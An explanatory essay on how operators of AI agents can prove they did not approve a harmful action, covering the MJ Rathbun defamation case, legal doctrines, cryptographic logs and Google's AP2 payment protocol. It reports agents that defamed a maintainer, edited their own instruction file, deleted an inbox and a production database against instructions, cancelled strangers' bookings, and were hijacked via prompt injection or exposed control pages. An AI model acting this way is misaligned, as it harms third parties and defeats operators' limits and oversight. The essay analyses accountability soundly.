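# How the operator of an AI agent can prove that a harmful action was not approved

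## Why an operator's word is not enough

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or paying for things. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and gives it instructions and access. The language model inside the agent usually comes from a separate company, the model provider. Agents can work for hours or days between instructions, and some of their actions in that time harm people. The operator then often says that nobody told the agent to do it.

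That reply is a claim about approval, which means the operator's permission for an action or for a class of actions that includes it. Non-approval is the absence of that permission. Its effect in law or in a dispute depends on the setting, but the operator always has to persuade somebody else, perhaps the injured person, an employer, a platform or a court. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) follows the scholar Mark Bovens in describing accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify his conduct, and a forum, which questions him and passes judgment. The forum needs evidence besides the actor's word, and in the best-documented case so far it had very little.

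### The MJ Rathbun case

On 11 February 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1373*), an agent named MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on one's own computer. Shambaugh had closed its request to change matplotlib's code under a project rule that requires a human who understands the change. The agent's post accused him of prejudice, speculated about his insecurities and presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh described the episode a day later in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). At that point he thought it likely that no human had ordered the attack, but he had no idea who the operator was. Gizmodo reported that The Wall Street Journal could not identify the operator either.

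The operator came forward anonymously within a week. By his account, which Shambaugh quotes on The Shamblog, he had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. He had told it to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, schedule its own reminders, and blog often about its work so that he could read the blog instead of getting messages. His own messages were short, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told him about a comment on its code, he usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack, when the agent passed on the angry reactions, he says he told it only to act more professionally.

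The operator made three brief statements about the attack. He said he had not instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not reviewed the post before it was published. Between these two denials, the version on The Shamblog has him saying that he *did* tell the agent what to say or how to respond. A "not" is almost certainly missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he flatly denied initiating the post or reading it beforehand. The copy in the AI Incident Database has the same odd clause, but it reprints Shambaugh's post, so it can't confirm the operator's original wording. A reader who has only these copies cannot tell whether the operator or a copyist made the mistake.

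He also published SOUL.md, the plain-English file of standing instructions that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, then added "Everything else is fair game." The agent had permission to rewrite this file, which had no reliable history, and the operator could not say when some of the more combative lines were added. He guessed that it was after he connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for agents, according to a passage of his statement copied by a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

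His account was also harder to check because he had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything the agent did, and because he let the agent run for six days after the attack without explaining why.

Shambaugh weighed three hypotheses on The Shamblog and put odds on each:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it (75%). The operator may have written a combative personality file himself, or the agent may have edited the file into that state; Shambaugh thought the truth lay somewhere between.
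- The operator told the agent to write the attack, or saw it coming and approved it (20%).
- There was no autonomous agent, and a human wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it (5%).

He gives detailed evidence for the first hypothesis. As he had set out in an earlier post on The Shamblog, he found activity around the clock for 59 hours in data from GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, with the attack published eight hours in. The research and the long posts came too fast for a person working by hand. The style was a language model's, while the operator's own statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. But nearly all of this is evidence about whether a machine wrote the text. A machine would have written it just as fast, in the same style and during the same 59 hours, if the operator had sent it one line telling it to hit back. The evidence therefore counts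 heavily against the 5% hypothesis but does little to distinguish the other two. The programmer Simon Willison made much the same point at the time, saying that the behaviour looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but that prompting one to do it is trivial.

The evidence that does separate the two explanations is weaker. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator wanted to make trouble. The agent also wrote in a comment that it received its guidance about arguing with maintainers only after the incident, but the same comment claims that the agent deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it much. The only other support for the operator's account is the operator's word. Against that account, Shambaugh listed the operator's anonymity, the six days, the operator's ability to message the agent at any point in the 59 hours,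 and the lack of any activity logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub. His estimate is no higher than 75% because those logs are missing.

Such logs probably existed. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, describes a tool that merges an installation's logs, session transcripts and configuration changes into one timeline, which an investigator can use to reconstruct conversations and the agent's tool use. Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent for the history of SOUL.md but got only one version of the file. The shutdown notice, which a commenter on Hacker News quoted, announced the permanent deletion of the agent's virtual machine and described its internals as "unrecoverable" from then on. If the operator's account was true, the deletion would destroy the best evidence for it.

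### Four states of an action

"I did not approve it" can describe quite different situations. An action can stand in any of four relations to what the operator permitted.

- An approved action has the operator's permission, by name or as a member of a class. An instruction to fix bugs in scientific software approves a particular fix the operator has never heard of.
- A forbidden action is one the operator ruled out. Summer Yue, an AI researcher at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting her inbox without asking, according to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*.
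- An action outside the limits crosses a boundary that the operator drew without having that action in mind. An agent with permission to spend 50 dollars on train tickets spends 80, or books a hotel.
- A never-considered action is one that no instruction, prohibition or limit addresses. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenClaw agent reporting that a gym's booking site let it cancel other people's reservations, and that it had tried this on the person at the head of a waiting list, moving its user up a place. Few people who want a place in a gym class think to say anything about that beforehand.

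An action can be in one of four states, only one of which is approved. The other three all mean it was not approved, but an operator has to prove each of them differently.

If an action was forbidden, the operator can produce the prohibition. The operator must show that it existed before the harm, that it covered the action, and that nobody lifted it in between. The agent's own admission is a poor substitute. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (lifeof_jer) describes a company's coding agent that deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds and then, when asked, listed the safety rules it had broken. Because a language model composed that list after the deletion, the rules as they stood beforehand would be better evidence.

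To prove that an action was outside the agent's limits, the operator has to show both what the limits were and what the agent did. This is easier when a computer enforces the limits, because the service that allowed or refused the request may have its own record. The operator still has to show that he did not widen the limits or give the agent a second, broader permission.

A never-considered action leaves nothing to produce. No document mentions it, and the operator's case consists entirely of that silence.

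Whether an unforeseen action was approved depends partly on the default in the operator's instructions. If they amount to "do these things and nothing else", an action nobody thought of falls outside the limits, and the operator can point to the list. MJ Rathbun's file had the opposite default. Read literally, "Everything else is fair game" approves every action that the two prohibitions before it do not cover, including those the operator never considered. The attack on Shambaugh then fits three of the four descriptions. It was forbidden, if a smear counts as being an asshole. It was approved as a member of a class, if the fair-game line, the order to blog about its work and the operator's habit of answering "respond how you want" count as approval. Or, by the operator's account, he had never considered it. Even perfect logs could show only whether he gave a specific order, not how much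 his general permissions covered.

### Why a negative needs a complete record

Proving that an operator never ordered an action requires all of the operator's messages to the agent, because any missing one could contain the order. A single genuine message, such as "write something nasty about him", is enough to prove that an order existed, even if all the others are lost.

If an order appears in the surviving record of what the operator communicated to the agent before the harm, the operator gave that order. The absence of an order from the record shows that he gave none only if the record is complete, meaning that it omits no communication that could have been an order. An operator who hands over a thousand harmless messages still has to show that he sent no others.

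An incomplete record can still be evidence, but its strength depends on why it has gaps. Shambaugh's odds, leaving out the 5%, are 75 to 20 against the operator's involvement. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that involvement could only have meant a written order. If a log holds nine tenths of the operator's messages, the rest were lost at random, and no order appears in it, then a real order had one chance in ten of escaping the log. The 20 therefore shrinks to 2, and the probability of an order falls from about 21% to under 3%. But if the operator chose which tenth to delete, an order would have been the first thing to go. Its chance of escaping the log is then close to one, and the odds stay at about 75 to 20 however many innocent messages remain. Someone reading the log may be unable to tell whether the missing messages were lost at random or deleted by choice.

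It is also hard to say what *M* contains. Besides sending chat messages, an operator can instruct an agent by editing its personality file, adding a scheduled task, or leaving text where the agent will read it. He can also use a second device or ask a friend to do it. The relevant period starts on the day he set the agent up, since an instruction from that day may still be in force when the harm occurs. Even a full transcript would miss one possibility in Shambaugh's second hypothesis, which is that the operator may have seen the attack coming and let it go ahead without typing anything. Only a record of what he opened and when could be evidence of that, and it would show that the text was on his screen, not that he read it.

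People without access to the operator's machine can establish even less. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) defines traceability as whether someone can reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions after the fact. Outsiders can usually reconstruct only the agent's public actions. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, investigated hundreds of malicious software packages that agents had uploaded to a public code library. They had access to the packages but not to the agents' other behaviour or written reasoning. In the Rathbun case, Nguyen and colleagues found that the only identifiable actor was the agent, which operated under an invented human identity while its operator stayed out of reach.

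### Hashes, keys, signatures, timestamps and tokens

An operator who controls the computer can edit anything on it, including its logs and clock. A record therefore persuades other people only to the extent that someone can check it without trusting the operator. Methods for making records checkable in this way are older than AI agents and use a few standard tools.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The method is designed so that nobody can, in practice, find two files with the same hash. If the operator had published a hash of his statement, anyone with a copy of the statement could have checked whether a "not" was missing. A hash protects a record only if someone else has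 held the hash since before the dispute, because an operator who keeps both the file and the hash can change the file and compute a new hash. A record is tamper-evident if it is built so that others can detect later changes.

Signing keys are very long numbers that come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone.

A digital signature is a string computed from a document's hash and the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the document. A valid signature shows that somebody holding the private key signed exactly this text. Shambaugh described a simpler test on The Shamblog. He asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to send him a unique string and then post it from one of the agent's accounts, because only someone who controlled the account could do both.

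A message sent from an operator's account or signed with the operator's key does not prove what the operator intended. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning from the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly that many people had left the control page of their OpenClaw installation open to the internet. A stranger who found such a page could read every credential the agent used, including signing keys, then pose as the operator and insert messages into ongoing conversations. A message in the operator's name may therefore come from somebody else. Even when the operator does sign a text, they may not have read or understood it. The intent gap is the difference between what a signature proves, which is that a particular key signed the text, and what the person meant.

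The date on an ordinary file comes from the computer's own clock, which the owner can set to any time. With a trusted timestamp, an outside service receives the hash of a document, adds the current time and signs the two together. This proves that the document existed by that time. The proof matters for a prohibition because a rule against personal attacks counts for much less if the operator could have written it after the agent made one.

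An access token is a string that a program sends to an online service in place of a password. The service checks what the token permits and when it expires, then accepts or refuses the request. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires or the operator cancels it.

Three designs for proving non-approval combine these tools in different ways. A signed intent record is a statement of what the agent may do, which the operator signs with a private key before the agent acts. A delegation token is a credential that the agent presents to a service and that allows only certain actions for a limited time. The token's scope is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times it covers. An interaction log records the messages between operator and agent and the agent's actions.

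## What non-approval changes in law and in disputes

An operator who proves that he did not approve a harmful action may still have to pay for it. The proof helps when the other side's claim depends on what he wanted, knew or permitted, but many claims do not. The rules below are mostly American, and few mention AI agents. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that no federal guidance specifically addressed AI agents, Forkast reports, and a proposed AI AGENT Act was still a draft. Courts therefore have to apply older rules about employees, brokers and tools.

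### When the agent's act counts as the operator's

Agency law deals with people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers and shop assistants. The person they act for is the principal. In a June 2026 review of liability for AI agents, the law firm FKKS expects American courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised what it did. The firm relies on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that judges often follow. Authority can arise in several ways:

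- Actual authority comes from what the operator communicated to the agent. It is express if he gave an instruction or switched on a permission.
- Implied authority is actual authority that follows from the task or from habit. An operator who has let an agent renew software subscriptions for months without comment has probably approved the next renewal.
- Apparent authority comes from what the operator led somebody else to believe. If a shop puts an agent on its website and the agent promises a refund, the customer can reasonably rely on the promise, even if the shop had told the agent never to make one.
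- Ratification is approval after the event. If an agent buys a printer nobody asked for, and the company knows this and keeps the printer, the company has accepted the purchase.

A private prohibition is a good defense against a claim of express authority, but it doesn't help against a claim of apparent authority, because the customer never saw it. If the claim is implied authority, an honest log may even hurt the operator, since it can show that the operator didn't object for months while the agent did the same kind of thing. MJ Rathbun's operator kept telling his agent to respond how it wanted, and those messages could be used to argue that it had implied authority to publish whatever reply it chose.

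The operator's records must also cover the period after the harm, because what he does then can ratify the act, turning an unapproved act into an approved one. FKKS describes the typical case as knowingly accepting the benefits of the act. The Restatement also includes conduct from which others can reasonably assume consent. Leaving an agent running is ambiguous. An operator who has not heard about the harm cannot ratify it, since ratification requires knowledge of what happened. MJ Rathbun's operator heard of the angry reactions and let the agent run for six days. A claimant could call that acceptance, and the operator could reply that he told the agent to act more professionally and gained nothing from the post. The claimant's argument gets stronger each day, so an operator who wants to avoid ratifying the act should promptly stop the agent or cancel the access it misused, take down what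 he can, tell the injured person, and record when he did each of these things.

These rules fit software only loosely. A human agent agrees to act for the principal and can be sued for ignoring instructions, while a program can neither agree nor pay damages. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a 2026 commentary for a Harvard law journal, quotes the Restatement's view that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Taken literally, this means that an AI agent has no authority to exceed, and whatever it does is the operator's act, just as a car's movements are the driver's. A record of the agent's limits would then not affect whose act it was, though it could still be evidence of the operator's intent and care.

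The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. An operator whose agent bought the wrong thing therefore cannot escape the sale just by proving that nobody reviewed it. A stronger defence may be to prove that the purchase was outside the agent's limits and that the seller knew of those limits. FKKS considers the law unsettled for consumers who use agents to shop, and expects the outcome to depend on the authority they delegated, what the seller could reasonably believe, and which confirmations the agent's software required.

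### The defence that California bars

Air Canada tried an early version of the rogue-agent argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot on its website had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he had travelled. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The policy page was, in effect, a public record that the airline had not approved the chatbot's answer, but it did not protect the airline because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

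California has since barred the argument by statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (Assembly Bill 316), in force since 1 January 2026, applies when a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence and alleges that the AI caused harm. The defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section covers an operator because he has used the agent.

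Under the section, a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, which he must prove himself, and the text expressly includes evidence on causation and foreseeability. He can also offer evidence of the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, a law firm's note on the bill, stresses that the bill does not impose strict liability. The plaintiff must still prove that the AI caused the harm and that the harm was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct.

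The barred argument runs from a premise (the agent acted without an order) to a conclusion (so the operator is not responsible). California has closed off the conclusion. The premise may still be true, and on the wording of the section an operator can probably prove it for other purposes:

- He can answer an allegation of intent. If the plaintiff claims that he ordered an attack, his messages to the agent are evidence of what he ordered.
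- He can dispute causation. A log might show that a stranger who had broken into the agent's control page sent the order, or that the harmful message came from somebody else's agent.
- He can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, for instance because the agent had done the same job a thousand times without trouble.
- He can point to the fault of others, such as a model provider or a platform, so that a court divides responsibility among them. The agent cannot take a share, as it is neither a person nor a legal entity.
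- He can try to limit the award. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and an operator who never wanted the harm is some way from all of them.

A written rule against deleting databases may be an operator's best evidence that it did not approve a deletion, but the rule also shows that its author had thought of the danger. Foreseeability is less of a problem for the operator when nobody had considered the action, but only if the failure to consider it was reasonable. Courts ask what a sensible person in the operator's place would have foreseen, so overlooking an obvious risk is no excuse.

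The operator's lawyer would also need to state exactly why the log is being offered as evidence, because a judge might exclude it if its only purpose was to suggest that the agent had a will of its own. This problem should not arise in a criminal prosecution, since section 1714.46 concerns plaintiffs' claims. The record's value also varies by state. A Texas law that took effect on the same day puts more weight on intentional misconduct than on impact, as Baker Botts notes, so proof that the operator intended no harm should count for more there.

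### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the court on a point. The party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In most civil cases that party must show that the point is more likely true than not, and in criminal cases the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

| Kind of claim | Who bears the burden | What proof of non-approval does |
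|---|---|---|
| Crime | The prosecution, on the act and on any mental element | Can defeat intent, but may leave recklessness |
| Intentional civil wrong | The claimant, on intent as well as harm | Can defeat intent |
| Negligence | The claimant, on lack of care, causation and harm | Serves as evidence about care, for or against the operator |
| Strict or vicarious liability | The claimant, on the harm and the operator's legal link to it | Changes little |
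| Contract the agent made | Usually the party that relies on the agent's authority | Answers actual authority, but not apparent authority |
| Claim against a vendor under an indemnity | The operator, on whether the loss falls under the clause | May decide the case |
| Disputed electronic bank transfer | The bank, on whether the customer authorised it | Helps, unless the customer handed over access |

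In most of these claims, the operator does not formally have to prove that he gave no order. If a civil court adopted Shambaugh's odds in the MJ Rathbun case, it would find only a 25% chance that a human wrote, ordered or approved the attack. A claimant who had to prove this would lose, even if the operator had produced no log. But the operator can't count on that, because the claimant can demand his records before trial. If he has deleted them, the court may find his account less credible than Shambaugh did.

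### Crimes and intentional wrongs

Non-approval matters most when the claim requires a guilty mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers a case in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. The user did not intend the crime, and the agent cannot have criminal intent because it is software, so possibly nobody is guilty. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

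The operator's innocence in such a case depends on his state of mind, and an order is only one sign of what that was. Krook cites an English appeal case, *R v Gianetto* (1997), to show how little it takes to encourage a crime. If a man tells a husband that he intends to kill the husband's wife, and the husband replies "oh goody", the reply is enough to count as encouragement. The comparison with agents is imperfect, because an accomplice normally needs a guilty partner and software cannot be one, but it suggests what a prosecutor would look for. If an operator read his agent's plan for an attack and typed "nice", the log would hardly clear him, even though he gave no order.

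Some crimes require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Evidence that the operator forbade the act helps less against these charges, particularly if the agent had ignored the same prohibition before. Krook proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a user could be convicted despite proof that they never wanted the crime. Krook also proposes separate intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards.

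Liability under hacking law can depend on intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that hacking laws worded this way are poorly suited to harm by agents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports experts' doubts that US law covers rogue agents, at a time when the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

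Authorisation under that Act is different from the operator's approval. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops through users' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal district court found that the assistant entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" and ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order in August. As Wu explains, the judges reasoned that the assistant runs on the user's own computer, so it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. They did not decide what would follow if a provider controlled the agent differently, and many agents now run on their providers' servers.

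An operator's records can therefore show whether he sent the agent to a website, but not that the website's owner authorized the access. If the law treats the user as the one who accesses a system, a user whose agent broke into one without being asked has to argue that he did not access it "intentionally".

### Negligence

A negligence claim depends on whether the operator took reasonable care. FKKS expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent before deployment, monitored its output, kept humans involved and responded to incidents. An operator can fail on every one of these without approving the harmful action, and its statement that it did not know what the agent was doing may even be the claimant's best evidence.

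The coding agent mentioned earlier, which deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, illustrates the difference. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. It found a token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, the token could delete production data, and the provider's platform didn't ask for a second confirmation. If one of the car rental businesses had sued PocketOS, the written rules would have proved that PocketOS had forbidden the deletion, but the business could have asked why PocketOS had left a token with that power where the agent could find it. PocketOS could have tried to pass part of the blame to the cloud provider for acting on a single request, and section 1714.46 would still have allowed that kind of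 evidence.

In a negligence case, the useful records mostly show what the operator did to keep the agent within its limits. Baker Botts lists test results, monitoring logs, evidence of human oversight in high-stakes decisions and audit trails for model updates. The record should also include any prohibition on the action, but a court is likely to give the prohibition more weight if a technical control supported it. FKKS adds that the standard of care will change as practice matures, and that deploying a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight may seem reasonable today but negligent later.

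### Liability without fault

Under vicarious liability, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Forbidding the act does not necessarily remove that liability. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English bus company had given its drivers printed instructions not to obstruct rival buses. A driver obstructed one anyway and caused a crash. The company had to pay because he was still doing his job, although in a way it had forbidden.

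The employer is not liable if the employee was on "a frolic of his own", a phrase from *Joel v. Morison*, an 1834 English case that Wu cites. If courts extended these rules to AI agents, an agent that smeared a maintainer to get its code accepted would probably still be acting within the scope of its work for the operator. It is hard to say what would count as a frolic for a program with no personal affairs, but secretly using the operator's computer to mine cryptocurrency might come close.

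Product liability falls mainly on those who make and sell the agent. FKKS expects claimants to argue that an agent was defective because it lacked safeguards or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. Proof that the operator never approved the action would then support a claim against the vendor. Courts have also allowed claims against vendors under agency law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims on the theory that Workday, which sells AI screening tools, had acted as the agent of the employers that used them.

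An operator who has paid the injured person may want to recover the money from the vendor, and his records could help him do so. FKKS notes that businesses can require vendors to indemnify them, or cover their losses, for "unauthorized autonomous conduct". To claim under such a term, the operator would have to prove that the conduct was unauthorised. Vendors may in turn make human oversight a condition of the contract, in which case the operator's log also has to show that a human was overseeing the agent. Such contracts allocate losses between the companies that sign them but do not bind consumers or regulators.

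### The Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, rejected the excuse that an AI agent had gone rogue at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He objected to talking about AI tools as if they were people. If someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports his view that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. According to Brinsa, he added that when AI companies had claimed that a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

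That last remark concerns agents that obeyed and leaves open the case of an agent that did something nobody asked for. Brinsa offers PocketOS as an example of an agent breaking its rules. Ferguson's earlier views suggest that he would care about the difference. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed penalising Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, merely because customers could use it to write fake reviews. He wanted proof that the company knew or had reason to know of the unlawful use. An operator is closer to the harm than a toolmaker, but an interaction log can help to establish whether the operator directed the agent's action or knew about it.

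The remarks are not law, as Brinsa also says, and the FTC still has to prove its case. But it doesn't have to prove that a business meant to deceive consumers, so a shop whose agent lies to customers gains little by showing that nobody told the agent to lie. Zweifel-Keegan, a commentator, predicts that companies facing FTC investigations will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. No rule yet requires such logs.

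### Disputed payments

Non-approval has the clearest legal value for American consumers in disputes over bank transfers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, limit what customers lose to unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. According to *AI in banking*, a guide from the software vendor Backbase, the customer loses at most 50 dollars if he reports the problem within two days, but his loss can be unlimited if he waits long enough. If the dispute goes to court, the Act makes the bank prove that the customer authorised the transfer.

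The protection has an exception that matters a great deal for agents. A customer who gives someone his card or login bears the cost of what that person does with it, whatever limits he set, until he tells the bank that the permission has ended. In an example from Backbase's guide, a man hands over his payment cards so that a friend can buy him a sandwich, and the friend buys a Tesla. The man can't get his money back from the bank. If courts treat an AI agent like the friend, even a validly signed instruction to spend ten dollars on a sandwich would not help the customer against his bank. A dated notice to the bank that the agent may no longer use the account would help with any later transfer.

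The comparison may not hold. Regulation E refers to a "person" who received the means of access, and a program is not a person, though the company that runs it is. If the program is only the customer's instrument, as it is under the Restatement, the bank could argue that the customer started the transfer himself, and if that argument succeeded he would be no better off.

Banks have begun to protect themselves from liability for what AI agents do. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reported in June 2026 that banks had no agreed way to confirm an agent's authority or decide who absorbs the loss when it errs. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported that Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase restricted outside agents in October. Bank of America intended to keep its limits until it had worked out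 who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and wanted a human to approve money leaving an account.

The terms that followed in November put the risk on customers. TechRadar's report, by Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, described them as leaving customers on their own if an agent makes a mistake or somebody hacks it. Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, gives the details from TechCrunch's reporting:

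- Citi makes customers responsible for whatever happens through a third-party AI tool that they have let into their accounts, including what hackers do if the tool leaks the login.
- PNC and Citizens issued similar terms or warnings in the same week, after JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced such policies in October.
- The banks say they will not reverse transactions that an automated assistant started, whether or not they were mistakes.
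- Customers who use Citi's own agents do not take on the extra liability.

Citi's terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). The report adds that Wells Fargo's terms were to apply from 24 November. A clause like Citi's makes the customer's evidence irrelevant in a dispute with the bank, because the contract treats a transfer as the customer's own even if they prove they never approved it.

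It is unclear whether the clauses would stand up in court. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let customers sign away the rights it gives them, so a bank cannot increase their liability by contract. The part about an agent's own mistakes may survive, because the Act's exception for customers who hand over access already supports it. The part about hackers looks weaker, because a customer who gave his login to an agent did not give it to the thief who stole it from the agent, and the Act's liability limits exist largely for thefts. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies are unfair to customers.

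## Signed records of what the operator intended

Engineers have worked hardest on proof of approval for disputed purchases. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for how an agent proves to a shop and a payment company that the person it buys for has permitted the purchase. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added rules for purchases an agent makes while that person is away. AP2 calls the operator the "user" and its signed records of intent "mandates". The shop gets its copy of a mandate before it completes the sale, so neither side can swap in a different version later.

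### How an agent gets a signed mandate

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the protocol's specification, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The credential provider, for instance a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase it has checked.
- The merchant signs its offer and checks that the agent may buy these particular items.
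- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the shop.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

One company can play several or all of these five roles. A language model may run any of them except the trusted surface, which must consist of ordinary program code. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a product description, takes over its behaviour. The protocol therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker. If a model controlled the approval screen, it could show the user one purchase and have him sign another.

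The shopping agent still drafts the mandate, and the specification does not define how the agent works out what the user wants. The user is protected because he sees the draft on a screen the model does not control.

AP2 has two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each has an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets limits, called constraints, on a purchase that nobody has chosen yet. A closed mandate approves one particular cart at one price.

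If the user is present, he looks at the finished cart and signs the closed mandates himself. If he is away, the purchase runs as follows, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*:

1. The user tells the agent what he wants. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays the drafts. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both with his private key.
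3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it that includes the items and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and signs them with a key of its own.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandates.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

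In the documentation's example, the user lets an agent buy one pair of gold sneakers from one named shop for at most $200, and the permission expires after an hour. The agent finds the sneakers for $199.

Each open mandate contains the agent's public key. A thief who copies the mandate can't use it, because only the agent has the matching private key. The key also helps in a dispute, since it ties the purchase to one agent and not just to the company that supplies the agent. The key can't show why the agent chose the purchase.

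A hash ties the payment to the cart. The agent computes this hash from the merchant's signed description and puts it in both closed mandates, so nobody can attach approval for sneakers to a television. Another hash links each closed mandate to the open one it relies on.

AP2 also allows a simpler arrangement in which the company that provides the agent runs the approval screen and signs the mandate with its own key instead of the user's. The mandate then proves only that this company vouches for the user's consent. An operator who blames the company's agent for a purchase would have to rely on the same company's account of what he approved.

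### What the records prove in a dispute

The specification prescribes five checks before anyone relies on the records of a disputed purchase. The investigator must:

- verify the checkout mandate as the merchant should have done, including the signatures and every constraint
- recompute the hash of the merchant's signed cart instead of accepting the stated value
- confirm that the checkout receipt contains the hash of the closed checkout mandate
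- verify the payment mandate against the hash of the cart
- confirm that the payment receipt contains the hash of the closed payment mandate

If all five checks succeed, the specification treats the mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw." This slightly overstates the result, because the checks establish only what the trusted surface signed. Concluding that the screen clearly displayed the same thing requires a further assumption. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, lists faithful display as a requirement that a real system could fail to meet.

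The receipts are useful to an operator even when the purchase fails, because a merchant that rejects a mandate must return a signed receipt with an error message. If an agent tries to spend 80 dollars under a 50-dollar mandate, the operator gets a dated record from an outside company showing that the agent attempted something the operator had not approved.

AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how a user can get them. The agent and the merchant may each be able to supply the checkout mandate, and several payment companies may have the payment mandate. An operator who has wiped his computer could therefore still find copies, but he might have to ask the merchant he is in dispute with. The specification describes an automatic way to request the checkout mandate as very useful but leaves it for later.

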